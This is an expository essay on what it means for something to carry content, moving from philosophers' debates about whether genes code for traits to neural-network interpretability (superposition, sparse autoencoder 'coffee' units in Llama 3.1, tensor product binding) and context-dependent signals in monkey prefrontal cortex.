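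John Maynard Smith, an evolutionary biologist, suggested a version of the idea that genes set the parameters of development. On this view, genes help determine which of several possible paths an embryo takes, rather than describing its final form. This is a reasonable account of what many genes do, but it applies equally well to the temperature of an alligator egg, which helps determine whether the embryo becomes male or female.

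An account based on natural selection looks more promising because it allows for error. If selection favoured a gene because it produced long legs, then the gene is supposed to produce long legs, even in an animal whose legs stay short because something else went wrong. The thalidomide instruction disappears, since selection never favoured rudimentary limbs. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, adds that selection distinguishes genes from weather. Snow and wind also affect how snow gums grow, but unlike the trees' genes, they don't exist because of those effects.

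Wheeler has two objections. The first uses an imagined animal in which a gene for a thick coat is physically linked to a gene for blue eyes. The coat helps the animal survive, eye colour makes no difference, and the eye gene spreads only because it is linked to the coat gene. Wheeler thinks we would still say that the eye gene codes for blue eyes, so selection can't be necessary for coding. A defender of the selection test could deny that the gene codes for blue eyes.

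His other objection, that selection isn't sufficient for coding, is more convincing. The philosopher Matteo Mameli imagines a species of butterfly with no genetic variation. Females learn the taste of the plant on which they hatch and later lay their eggs on plants that taste the same. One female mislearns the taste and lays on a new kind of plant, which happens to make her offspring bigger and fitter. Their learning works normally, so they lay on the new plant too, and eventually their descendants replace all the other butterflies. Selection has favoured hatching on the new plant, with no change in any gene. If selection were sufficient for coding, the plant would code for large butterflies.

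Inheritance, the remaining test for what codes for a trait, also fails. If doctors replaced a child's inherited gene for brown eyes with one for blue eyes, we would have as much reason to say that the new gene codes for eye colour as we had for the old one. Animals also inherit much besides genes. Young beavers, for example, inherit a dam and the changed river around it. Mameli notes that human legs reliably develop their usual shape partly because each generation experiences about the same gravity as the last.

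### A producer and a consumer

Wheeler's own test keeps covariation as one condition and adds two more, which he calls *arbitrariness* and *homuncularity*.

He explains arbitrariness with the example of a doorstop. Many objects could hold his office door open, as long as they are heavy enough and don't block the way. A brain state that could guide him to a suitable book on the shelf qualifies because of the information it carries, such as that the book is heavy. A state is arbitrary in his sense when anything that carried the same information in that system could replace it, regardless of the replacement's weight or shape.

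A system is homuncular when we can usefully divide it into parts with distinct jobs, where some parts produce information that others consume. The name comes from the homunculus, an imaginary little person in the head, but the parts don't have to understand anything. In protein synthesis, the transcription and splicing machinery is the producer, ribosomes and transfer RNAs are the consumer, and mRNA passes from one to the other.

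Requiring a code to have a producer rules out most of the environment. Some plants flower when the days grow longer. Day length seems arbitrary as a cue, since a plant could have evolved to use another, and the plant uses it, but nothing put an instruction to flower into the length of the day. Nest temperature seems to be ruled out for the same reason.

Wheeler argues that DNA has no producer that encodes it. A cell gets its DNA by copying, which he denies is encoding. He also doesn't count natural selection as the producer, because then the linked gene for blue eyes would have no content. He concludes that mRNA codes for proteins but genes don't code for anything. DNA is more like the light that falls on a retina, which affects what a person does but isn't an instruction to do it.

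Godfrey-Smith gives the natural reply, that DNA gets its meaning from the mRNA made from it. Maynard Smith compares transcription to putting a message into Morse code, which changes the form of the message but not its content. Wheeler answers that in animals and plants much more happens than transcription. A cell can splice the same RNA in different ways to make several proteins, and it can add, remove or replace individual bases, so knowing the DNA alone is often not enough to tell which protein the cell will make.

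This shows that the content of a stretch of DNA may depend on context, but not that DNA has no content. A C compiler also adds things that are missing from the source, and we still call the source a program. The argument therefore has to rest on the missing producer, and bacteria are a problem for it. Their mRNA generally needs no splicing, and transcription builds it by matching bases to a DNA template, much as a cell does when it copies DNA. If copying DNA isn't encoding, it is hard to see why copying it into RNA is. Wheeler extends his conclusion to bacteria mainly because he prefers a single account.

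Wheeler gives Clark the kind of answer he needs on explanatory equality, because he singles out mRNA for its place in the system, regardless of how much it contributes. But this doesn't much help a biologist who wanted to say that genes code for traits, because it puts genes in the same category as nest temperature.

### Whether the code stops at the protein

Godfrey-Smith argues that DNA codes only for the order of amino acids in a protein. He reaches this conclusion by asking what problem the idea of a genetic code solved.

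By the middle of the twentieth century, biologists knew that cells make proteins with amino acids in a particular order, but not how they do it. One idea was that other proteins put the amino acids in order, but then something has to order the amino acids in those proteins too. DNA and mRNA solve this problem by serving as templates made of a different material, with a rule that links triplets of bases to amino acids. Godfrey-Smith thinks the idea of coding belongs to this way of ordering amino acids. Once the chain of amino acids exists, it folds, reacts with other molecules and affects the rest of the body through ordinary causes. He doubts that genes code even for the protein's folded shape.

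His analogy is a takeaway order. If you order the extra-large pizza knowing that it will make the delivery late, you still haven't ordered a late delivery. A message can reliably have effects that are not part of its content, and a gene's effects on camouflage or cooperation may be like that.

He also imagines a world without a genetic code. Before biologists accepted DNA as the genetic material, some speculated that proteins might serve as templates for copies of themselves. Twenty kinds of connector molecule would each bind one kind of amino acid in the old chain and line up another of the same kind for the new one. A gene would then have been a sample of a protein rather than a description of one. Yet once the cell had made its proteins, development could have gone on much as it does now. Some traits would still appear in almost any environment, and others would vary with it. Genetic and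 environmental influences on traits would therefore still differ without a code, so the code can't be what distinguishes them.

Wheeler replies that the pizza example shows only that we need a way to decide which effects belong to a message's content, and he tries two. The first counts the effects a message has in normal surroundings, but it fails to exclude the late delivery, which is normal. The second counts only the effects that selection favoured. This excludes lateness but brings back the problem of the linked genes, because one would code for a thick coat and the other only for a protein. Wheeler finds nothing better, so he too concludes that, by default, genes code for nothing beyond proteins.

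This limits what we can conclude from Clark's point about explanation. Godfrey-Smith doesn't accept the myth of explanatory equality, since he agrees that genes have a very unusual role at one step, but he denies that this role extends to altruism or eye colour. A biologist can still say that a trait is mostly insensitive to the environment, or that a certain gene explains why two animals differ, but these are claims about causes, and the word "code" adds nothing to them.

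### Genes as records of past environments

The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks the contents of genes can extend to traits. In *Inherited Representations are Read in Development* (2012), he applies a general theory that ties a state's content to what it correlates with and to the evolved response of its consumer. He accepts that a linked gene that spread without being useful has no such content, and he counts this as a virtue of the theory.

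His main example is the ostrich, which hatches with calluses in two places where its skin will touch the ground. Skin ordinarily thickens in response to friction, but the embryo has no access to any cue in its surroundings that would show where the friction will be. The biologist Conrad Waddington proposed in 1942 that selection had favoured genes that start the process without friction. On Shea's account, the producer of the representation is that long episode of selection, and the consumer is the whole process by which a chick develops. Let $G$ be the genotype that produces the calluses and $C$ the condition that the skin will rub in those places. Because $G$ spread where $C$ held,

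$$P(C \mid G) > P(C)$$

Many things correlate without representing anything, so Shea also requires that the correlation help to explain why the system evolved, and that the chick's response be useful because $C$ holds. The genotype then has two contents: that the skin will rub there and that calluses should grow there. The first would be false if the birds changed their posture so that the skin no longer rubbed, and the second would be unfulfilled if a disease prevented the calluses from forming.

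Other animals get comparable information from their surroundings. The water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour when it detects a chemical associated with predators. Shea argues that development reads genes and chemical cues in the same sense, and that evolution sometimes shifts an animal's reliance from one to the other. He cites a study by Martin Lind and Frank Johansson of common frogs from fourteen islands. On islands where ponds dried up sooner, tadpoles developed faster on average. Tadpoles from islands with more varied ponds were better at adjusting their development when the researchers simulated drying in the laboratory. This makes sense if genes are a less reliable guide to local conditions on islands where ponds vary more.

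The frogs show that comparing genes with environmental cues as sources of information is useful, but they don't show that genes have the richer contents Shea describes. A sceptic could accept all the correlations without accepting those contents. Shea says his explanations could be restated without talk of representation, though he thinks they would then be less illuminating.

Shea agrees with the developmental systems theorists that genes have no special causal force in development. He singles them out for their history, a kind of reason that Clark said could survive when causal influence is evenly spread. But he allows that imitation in humans, and chemical marks that affect how genes work, might also carry inherited representations if they have the function of passing on traits, which gravity does not. A nutrient that an ostrich merely needs also differs from the chemical that *Daphnia*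 has evolved to detect, even if both are necessary for the outcome.

Shea also replies to the imaginary protein genes. He says that turning all of an embryo's DNA into protein at the start and throwing the DNA away would be a much less reliable way to make an organism, because stable DNA preserves information for later stages. That is a good reason to keep a protected store, but Godfrey-Smith imagined samples that stay in the nucleus, so his protein genes would be a protected store too.

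In *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?*, Ronald Planer objects that nothing in an individual's development is reading in Shea's sense. Cells use their genes throughout development, and many biologists call that reading, but Planer argues that Shea means something else by the word and conflates the two senses. A water flea develops differently depending on whether it meets the predator's chemical, but an ostrich chick has its genotype from the beginning, and the alternatives it was selected over were in other birds. The history of selection explains why ostriches have genes that produce calluses, but it is less clear that it adds anything to an account of how one chick grows them.

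## The concept of coffee in neural networks, from 1988 to 2026

Biologists who argue about what an ostrich's genes mean have to reconstruct how selection produced them. Engineers who train a neural network can record its entire training history, read every activation and weight, and change any of them to see what happens. They still find it hard to say what these numbers mean, and several of the examples they argue about involve coffee.

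### Cup with coffee minus cup without coffee

In the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers disagreed about *connectionism*, the view that networks of simple units are good models of the mind. Critics held that thoughts have parts. The thought that a cup contains coffee seems to include the concept of coffee, just as the sentence includes the word "coffee", but a pattern of activity across many units has no obvious part of that kind. During a debate in 1984, one critic, Zenon Pylyshyn, suggested finding it by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee.

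In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) tried this on an imaginary network in which each unit stands for a simple feature. In the table, 1 means the unit is active.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
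| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference represents coffee, but only coffee as it is in a cup. Smolensky pointed out that we could just as well start with a can, a tree or a man. He did not list the features for these, but a can of ground coffee would presumably leave dry brown grains touching metal, and a tree would leave small red fruit. Each subtraction gives a different pattern, and there is no more reason to call one of them *the* pattern for coffee than any other. The division into cup and coffee is also only approximate, because "brown liquid touching porcelain" is a feature of the two together.

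Kaplan's "I" is one word whose content varies, and a fixed rule determines that content from the context. Smolensky's coffee is closer to a single content represented by many patterns, so a fixed rule for it would have to determine the pattern from the content and the context. In a symbolic system, Smolensky wrote, the context of a symbol consists of the other symbols around it, whereas in a network the context changes the pattern itself. He proposed a looser connection than a fixed rule, in which the coffee patterns share a family resemblance. Because they overlap, they can have much the same effect on the rest of the network.

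How well this works depends on how much the features overlap. Coffee in a cup and coffee in a flask are both hot, brown and liquid, so a unit that detects those features would respond to both. Coffee fruit on a tree has none of them, so a network needs some other connection to apply what it has learned about the fruit to the drink.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that a part that changes with its surroundings is not a real constituent.

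Their argument concerns *systematicity*, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A theory of the mind should explain why. The classical explanation, which Jerry Fodor had defended with Pylyshyn, is that thoughts resemble sentences in an inner language. Both thoughts contain the same three symbols, and a mind that can put them in one order can put them in the other. This works only if the same symbol for John occurs in both thoughts, so Fodor and McLaughlin required that a constituent be present whenever the larger symbol is, just as anyone who writes "cup with coffee" must also write "coffee".

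Smolensky's coffee patterns don't meet this standard. The pattern left after subtracting the cup from a cup of coffee doesn't occur when the network represents a can of coffee, so the two thoughts share no part that means coffee. Nothing then explains why a mind that can think one of them can also think the other.

Fodor and McLaughlin's objection requires the coffee pattern to occur in every thought about coffee, but not to describe coffee fully. It therefore doesn't depend on the myth of the self-contained code.

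### Binding fillers to roles

Smolensky also proposed a more exact method, the *tensor product representation*. It uses two sets of vectors, or lists of numbers. *Fillers* stand for things such as John and Mary, and *roles* stand for positions such as subject and object. We bind a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role, and we represent a whole sentence by adding up the results.

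For example, let John be $(1, 2)$ and Mary $(3, 1)$, and let the subject role be $(1, 1)$ and the object role $(1, -1)$. Leaving out the verb, "John loves Mary" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

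and "Mary loves John" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

If we had just added John's vector to Mary's, both sentences would have had the vector $(4, 3)$, and we could not have told from it who loves whom.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) explains how to recover a filler from the sum. We multiply the sum by a vector whose product is 1 with the role we want and 0 with every other role. For the subject role here, that vector is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. It gives $(1, 2)$, the vector for John, when applied to "John loves Mary", and $(3, 1)$, the vector for Mary, when applied to "Mary loves John". Such a vector exists as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others.

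The filler for John adds different numbers to the total when John is the subject than when he is the object, but a fixed rule produces both sets of numbers from that one filler. Someone who knows the fillers and roles can work out the pattern for a combination they have never seen, which they could not do if the patterns shared only a family resemblance.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a part that isn't in the network can't cause anything. None of the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1 is specific to John, and his vector appears in our written calculation but not in the network. They also argued that binding allows systematicity but doesn't guarantee it, since an engineer could build a network that has the pattern for "John loves Mary" but not the one for "Mary loves John".

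Smolensky held that a network's activity can encode the tree structure of a sentence, and that this structure can explain what the network does even though only the units act on one another. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, notes that Smolensky's answer took up sixty-seven pages. Fodor (1997) subtitled his response, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, "Why Smolensky's solution still doesn't work".

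The demand for a separate physical part seems too strong, because John can make a difference without one. A later unit that adds half of 4 to half of −2 gets 1, the first number in John's vector, and its input would change predictably if someone else were the subject. The point about guarantees is better, although a programmer could also write a symbolic system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks bind fillers to roles, and in the 1990s no network handled ordinary English well enough for them.

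### Coffee with milk, or weak tea

Networks also have the opposite problem, in which the same state can have several meanings. It arises from *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress five features into two units and reconstruct them. The activations of two units correspond to a point in a plane, where only two directions can be at right angles to each other. When all the features were usually active, the networks kept only the two most important. When features were active less often, the networks kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When features were rarer still, the networks kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

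Suppose that the five features are coffee, tea, milk, sugar and lemon, in that order around the pentagon, each 72 degrees from the next. If coffee and milk are both fully active, their sum points exactly halfway between them, which is where tea is:

$$v_{\text{coffee}}+v_{\text{milk}} = (2\cos 72^\circ)\,v_{\text{tea}} \approx 0.618\,v_{\text{tea}}$$

Someone who sees only this point can't tell whether it means coffee with milk or weak tea. The obvious way to measure a feature is to see how far the point extends in that feature's direction. Tea gets the highest score, 0.62, even though it may be absent. Coffee and milk each get 0.19, and sugar and lemon get −0.5.

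What the point means depends on which combinations of features occur in the input. If only one feature is ever active at a time, the point must mean weak tea. If several can be active together but each is always either fully on or fully off, it must mean coffee with milk, because no other combination produces that point. (The 32 possible combinations give 31 different points, and only "none" and "all five" coincide.) The same two activations therefore have a definite but different content under each condition. The relevant context is the range of inputs that the network normally gets, much like the normal surroundings that Wheeler and Clark appealed to for genes. If a network gets both kinds of input, the two activations are ambiguous, and only activity elsewhere in the network could resolve the ambiguity.

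The toy networks in effect rely on features seldom occurring together. Their last stage can subtract a threshold from each measurement and replace any negative result with zero. When coffee alone is fully active, the measurements are 1 for coffee, 0.31 for its neighbours tea and lemon, and −0.81 for milk and sugar. Subtracting 0.31 leaves 0.69 for coffee and zero for the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a nonlinear readout can suppress small amounts of interference but shrinks the true values. With coffee and milk together, the same procedure would give a small value for tea and zero for both coffee and milk. This is a bad mistake, but it adds little to the network's average error if the combination is rare.

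Shi and colleagues also give a case in which the meaning of a unit's activation depends as much on the computation that reads it as on the inputs. Two features can share a single unit if, for example, coffee makes its activation positive and tea makes it negative. If the two rarely occur together, a computation that treats positive values as coffee and negative values as tea is almost always right. A linear computation, which can only multiply the activation by a fixed number and add a constant, misses at least half of the variation in each feature.

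### What "linear" can mean

Many researchers assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, that language models store features linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that this hypothesis combines two claims. *Linear representation* means the activations are a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. *Linear accessibility* means a linear function can recover each feature's value from the activations.

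Garg and colleagues prove that a layer must be much wider for the second claim to hold. Suppose that at most $k$ of $m$ possible features are active at once. With the best nonlinear reader, a layer needs a number of units roughly proportional to $k\log(m/k)$. With linear readers, it needs roughly $k^2\log m$, so doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width instead of doubling it. In both cases the width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a modest layer can hold an enormous number of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) similarly describes the favourable situation as one with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

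The direction that a feature adds to the activations can also differ from the direction used to detect it. If "cat" adds $(1, 0)$ and "happy" adds $(1, 1)$, a detector for "happy" should use $(0, 1)$, which ignores "cat". A detector that used $(1, 1)$ would respond to every cat, happy or not. A researcher who refers to *the* direction for a feature may mean either one.

### Autoencoders that look for one meaning per unit

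If a few units carry many features, a larger set of units might separate them again. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It describes each activation vector $h$ as a sum of directions from a long list,

$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n$$

where most of the numbers $a_i$ are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing $h$ accurately and for keeping activity low. Ideally each $a_i$ then measures one property that a person can recognise. Anthropic used the method in 2024 to find a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

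The preference for low activity amounts to an assumption about which inputs are common. An autoencoder with the five pentagon directions would tend to encode coffee with milk as weak tea, because one unit at 0.62 needs less activity than two units at 1. If coffee with milk is common, this encoding would be wrong.

Autoencoders produce far too many units for people to label by hand. Usually, another language model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a short description. Researchers score the description by how well it predicts the unit's activity on other text. The score doesn't depend on how the unit affects the model's output, and autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

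### The coffee units of Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined such labels in Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 8 billion weights. They used Llama Scope, a ready-made set of autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, each with 32,768 units. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the labels.

More than 150 of the units have labels that mention coffee. Four of them show how differently such units can behave.

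| Label | Layer | When the unit was active |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | 18 | On coffee words, with or without other words around them |
| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | 17 | Mostly near coffee words: on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | 18 | After "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word was "poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
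| "references to coffee" | 29 | On the letters "coff", in both "coffee shop" and "coffin" |

The "mentions of coffee" unit was active on coffee-related words in an English paragraph and in German and Japanese translations, although it missed some specialist terms such as "ristretto". Ronge and colleagues also *steered* the model by adding a multiple of the unit's direction to the activations. After the words "My favorite drink is", this changed the output from praise of margaritas to praise of coffee. Subtracting the direction moved the output away from coffee. For a prompt about a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil, the output changed from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

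The unit in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" appears to track letters that "coffee" shares with "coffin", rather than the drink. When Ronge and colleagues subtracted its direction during a sentence about a funeral, the output used "casket" instead of "coffin". The unit's activity and its effects therefore agree, and only the label is wrong. Another unit, labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", responded to the letters "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals". Ronge and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the claim that autoencoders find human concepts. The cases do count against that claim, but a unit that tracks a string of letters still has definite content, even if it isn't the content anyone hoped for.

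Ronge and colleagues judge the "references to drinks" unit too sensitive to context for people to interpret, at least under its present label. But the examples suggest a simple rule: the unit is active on whatever someone drinks or a cup contains. In Smolensky's terms, it would be a unit for a role, active whether coffee or poison fills that role. The few phrases in the study can't distinguish this rule from a cruder one based on the words "cup of". A researcher could separate the two by testing "she poured the poison into a glass and swallowed it", which contains only the role, and "the World Cup of 1998", which contains only the words.

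Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between units. Five units in layer 18 have coffee-related labels, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases for each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. The unit with the matching label had the strongest response of the five for only two of the lists. Three units in different layers share the label "references to coffee", yet they responded differently to the same text and had different effects when the researchers steered with them.

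The effect of steering depended on its strength. Adding a tennis unit's direction to the prompt "My favorite sport is" changed the answer from baseball to soccer, and to tennis only when the strength was doubled. Steering with a unit for coffee's effects on health produced a mention of coffee at a strength of 5 and "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8. A unit labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed an example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and stronger steering did not produce a pigeon.

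Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so we can't tell from the study how common these failures are. They also used a fixed random seed, and the soccer result for the tennis unit might have been an accident of one sample of text. Even so, they found the misleading labels without an exhaustive search. Anyone who wants to rely on a particular unit would have to test it in contexts its label doesn't mention.

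### A neuron that changes its meaning between datasets

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had given a related warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before sparse autoencoders became popular. Researchers often interpreted a neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by collecting the sentences that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with several collections of text and found that a neuron's top sentences could share an obvious theme in one collection and a quite different theme in another. A researcher who had used only one collection would have concluded, with apparently good evidence, that the neuron stood for a single simple concept. The same was true of directions that combined many neurons.

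They attribute this partly to the collections, each of which contains only a narrow range of English sentences, and partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. The pentagon shows in simplified form how this can happen. A neuron aligned with the tea direction would look like a tea detector in a collection of texts about tea. In a collection that mentions only coffee and milk, the sentences that activate it most strongly would be the ones that mention both.

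Looking at sentences from more collections would expose the illusion but might not reveal what the neuron means. To learn that, researchers need to know how later parts of the network use the neuron, which a list of the sentences that activate it most can't show.

### Whether architecture fixes a feature's direction

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that some features must keep the same direction in every context because of how language models are built. Llama and most other language models are *transformers*, which keep a vector for each word or piece of a word and add to it at each layer. Some of the operations that read this vector are linear, including the last, which multiplies it by a fixed table of weights to score every possible next word.

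Let $h(c)$ be the vector in context $c$, and let $f(c)$ be the value of some feature there, for instance whether the text is about France. Suppose that a linear reader $w$ recovers the feature in every context, so that

$$w \cdot h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for all } c$$

where $g$ turns the feature's values into numbers. Two contexts with the same value of $f$ must then give the same number. Their vectors can still differ, but only at right angles to $w$. Everything the reader uses therefore lies along one line, and that line depends on $w$ and not on the context.

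The proof is correct, but its premise already contains most of the conclusion. If one reader with fixed weights recovers a feature in every context, then the feature has a context-independent direction for that reader. The theorem doesn't establish which features meet this condition. Some may not, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones can even reverse within a single conversation. The theorem also fixes only the direction used to read a feature. Garg and colleagues distinguish this from the direction that carries the feature, which is the one Smolensky was asking about and which could still change with context.

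Saurez and colleagues trained small transformers to do division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear last stage with a nonlinear one. In one case the network answered about 95 per cent of new problems correctly, while a separate linear reader that they trained on the same activations managed only about 20 per cent. In other runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear reader succeeded too. A nonlinear stage can therefore use arrangements that a linear reader can't read. Ordinary transformers have nonlinear units inside every layer, so the argument about linear readers covers only part of what they do with their activations.

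Saurez and colleagues also looked for shared directions in a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, they compared the vector for a name, such as "France", with vectors for phrases that imply it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5 per cent of the heads, a country's name was closer on average to phrases about that country than to phrases about others. The figure was 97.6 per cent for animals, 89.6 per cent for emotions and 86 per cent for cartoon characters, where chance would give about half. So a name and a description of the same thing have something in common in most of the heads, but this relative closeness is a much weaker relation than lying along one line.

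### The subtraction again, with digits and sentences

Zhang and McCoy tested directly whether trained networks bind fillers to roles. Their method also amounts to a new version of the coffee subtraction. If a network uses tensor products, then changing one filler should change the activations by the same amount whatever the other fillers are. In their example,

$$\langle 2\;1\;7\rangle - \langle 3\;1\;0\rangle + \langle 3\;5\;0\rangle \approx \langle 2\;5\;7\rangle$$

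where each bracket stands for a network's activations after it has read that sequence of numbers. The last two terms on the left differ only in having 5 instead of 1 in the middle. Adding that difference to the activations for 2, 1, 7 should give the activations for 2, 5, 7.

Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In 99.2 per cent of cases, the result of the arithmetic was closer to the activations for the correct sequence than to those for any other sequence in the test. They then fitted a tensor product model to the networks' activations, with the numbers as fillers and the positions as roles. When they replaced the real activations with the model's approximations, the networks still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time. These networks learned binding through training, without having it built in. This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin,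 although it doesn't show that the architecture guarantees binding.

For English, Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They measured how the same change of subject altered the vectors that ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, produced for different sentences. The changes in the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 (an angle of about 27 degrees). Changing the subject therefore has much the same effect in different sentences, but not an identical one, roughly as Smolensky expected.

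A sparse autoencoder that Zhang and McCoy trained on the sentences, with some guidance, learned separate units for each combination of filler and role, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object". A list of such units does not show that these two have the actor in common. The tensor product model uses one vector for the actor in both roles, and Zhang and McCoy used this model to calculate the weights of a working autoencoder. Its reconstructions captured 96 per cent of the variance on average, slightly less than those of ordinary autoencoders. This suggests that some of Llama's many coffee units might combine one filler with different roles, though Zhang and McCoy did not study those units.

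Zhang and McCoy also intervened on three language models, the largest with about 20 billion weights. After "the actor will see the student", the prompt continued "the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". In the standard experiment, researchers copy an activation from a run in which the subject was "linguist" and check whether the output moves towards "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the replacement activation from the difference between "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject". The effects of the two methods had correlations above 0.999 across layers and word positions, so the later parts of the models respond to a calculated change of subject almost exactly as they respond to a real one. This is good evidence that the subject of the sentence makes a causal difference, even if no group of units is dedicated to it.

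The tensor product model predicted the activations even for some combinations of filler and role that Zhang and McCoy had left out of the fitting, so it does more than record the activations it was fitted to. But they specified the fillers and roles by hand and used sentences of only one form. For the language models, the fit is guaranteed to capture only a little over 60 per cent of the variance, so context may well alter the fillers in ways that the tensor product model doesn't capture.

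An actor is much the same sort of thing whether the actor sees a chef or a chef sees the actor. But coffee is a hot liquid in a cup and a fruit on a tree, and using a single coffee vector in both roles would not by itself supply that difference. Smolensky's example would therefore be a harder test than any of these sentences. One could fit the model to coffee in cups and cans, then check whether the same filler still works for coffee on a tree.

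## A brain signal that is used differently in different tasks

Smolensky's patterns for coffee change with context. Context can also leave a pattern mostly unchanged but alter how the rest of the system uses it. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) found what looks like a case of this in monkeys, reported in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*.

Two trained macaques, A and F, watched a patch of red and green dots for three-quarters of a second on each trial. Some of the dots drifted together to the left or right, and one colour outnumbered the other. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets, one red and one green, on opposite sides of the screen. A cue showed which task it was doing. In the motion task, the monkey earned a reward for choosing the target on the side the dots were drifting towards. In the colour task, it had to choose the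 target that matched the colour of most of the dots. The strength of the drift and the size of the colour majority varied at random, so the two kinds of evidence often favoured different targets.

Monkey A completed 163,187 trials and monkey F completed 123,550. Their choices depended heavily on the relevant evidence and only slightly on the irrelevant evidence. Something in the brain must therefore let the same drifting dots determine the eye movement in one task but not in the other. A common theory was that attention weakens the irrelevant evidence in the sensory areas, before it reaches the circuits that make the decision.

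### What the recordings showed

Mante and colleagues tested this theory by recording from the prefrontal cortex, in and around an area that helps select eye movements. They analysed 388 recordings of single cells and 1,014 of several cells at once. Single cells were hard to interpret because a typical cell responded to a mixture of the motion, the colour, the cue and the upcoming choice.

They therefore analysed the population as a whole. The firing rates of $N$ recordings at one moment form a list of $N$ numbers, or a point in an $N$-dimensional space, and the point traces a path as the rates change. They used regression to find four directions in this space, one each for the monkey's choice, the motion evidence, the colour evidence and the cue. They had recorded most of the cells in separate sessions, so each path is an average over many trials.

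While the dots were on the screen, the activity moved gradually along the choice direction, one way for each target, and it stayed there after the dots vanished. Motion and colour evidence each pushed the activity sideways in its own direction, and stronger evidence pushed it further. These sideways shifts had largely disappeared by the time the dots vanished.

The cue made little difference to the sideways pushes. Motion pushed the activity in nearly the same direction in both tasks, and only a little less strongly when it was irrelevant. In monkey A, strong motion during the colour task pushed the activity further in this direction than medium motion did during the motion task. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the choice, while the medium motion had a large one. The size of the signal therefore can't explain whether the monkey acts on it.

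The recordings gave little support to two alternative explanations. In one, the cue rotates the motion direction so that it lines up with the choice direction only when motion matters. In the other, the cue rotates the choice direction.

Monkey F's motion signals followed the same pattern, but its colour signals did not. Its brain activity for colour closely resembled its activity for a choice, and Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject the theory that the monkey's brain filtered out irrelevant colour early. Both monkeys had learned the colour task, so we cannot tell from their success how either brain handled colour.

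### A network that learned the same task

To find a mechanism that could do this, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units fed back into one another so that activity at one moment affected activity at the next. Each unit received a noisy motion input, a noisy colour input and a signal indicating the task. Training adjusted the weights until the network's output ended at +1 for one choice and −1 for the other. The design did not specify how to ignore the irrelevant input, which was as strong as the relevant one. The trained network's activity followed paths much like the monkeys', except that its motion and colour signals did not fade before the dots disappeared.

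The researchers then looked for states in which the network would stay if its sensory inputs stopped. In each task these states lay roughly along a line, called a *line attractor*, with one choice at each end. The position on the line records the evidence so far. An input pushes the activity off the line, and when the input stops, the activity quickly returns to the line, but not always to the same point.

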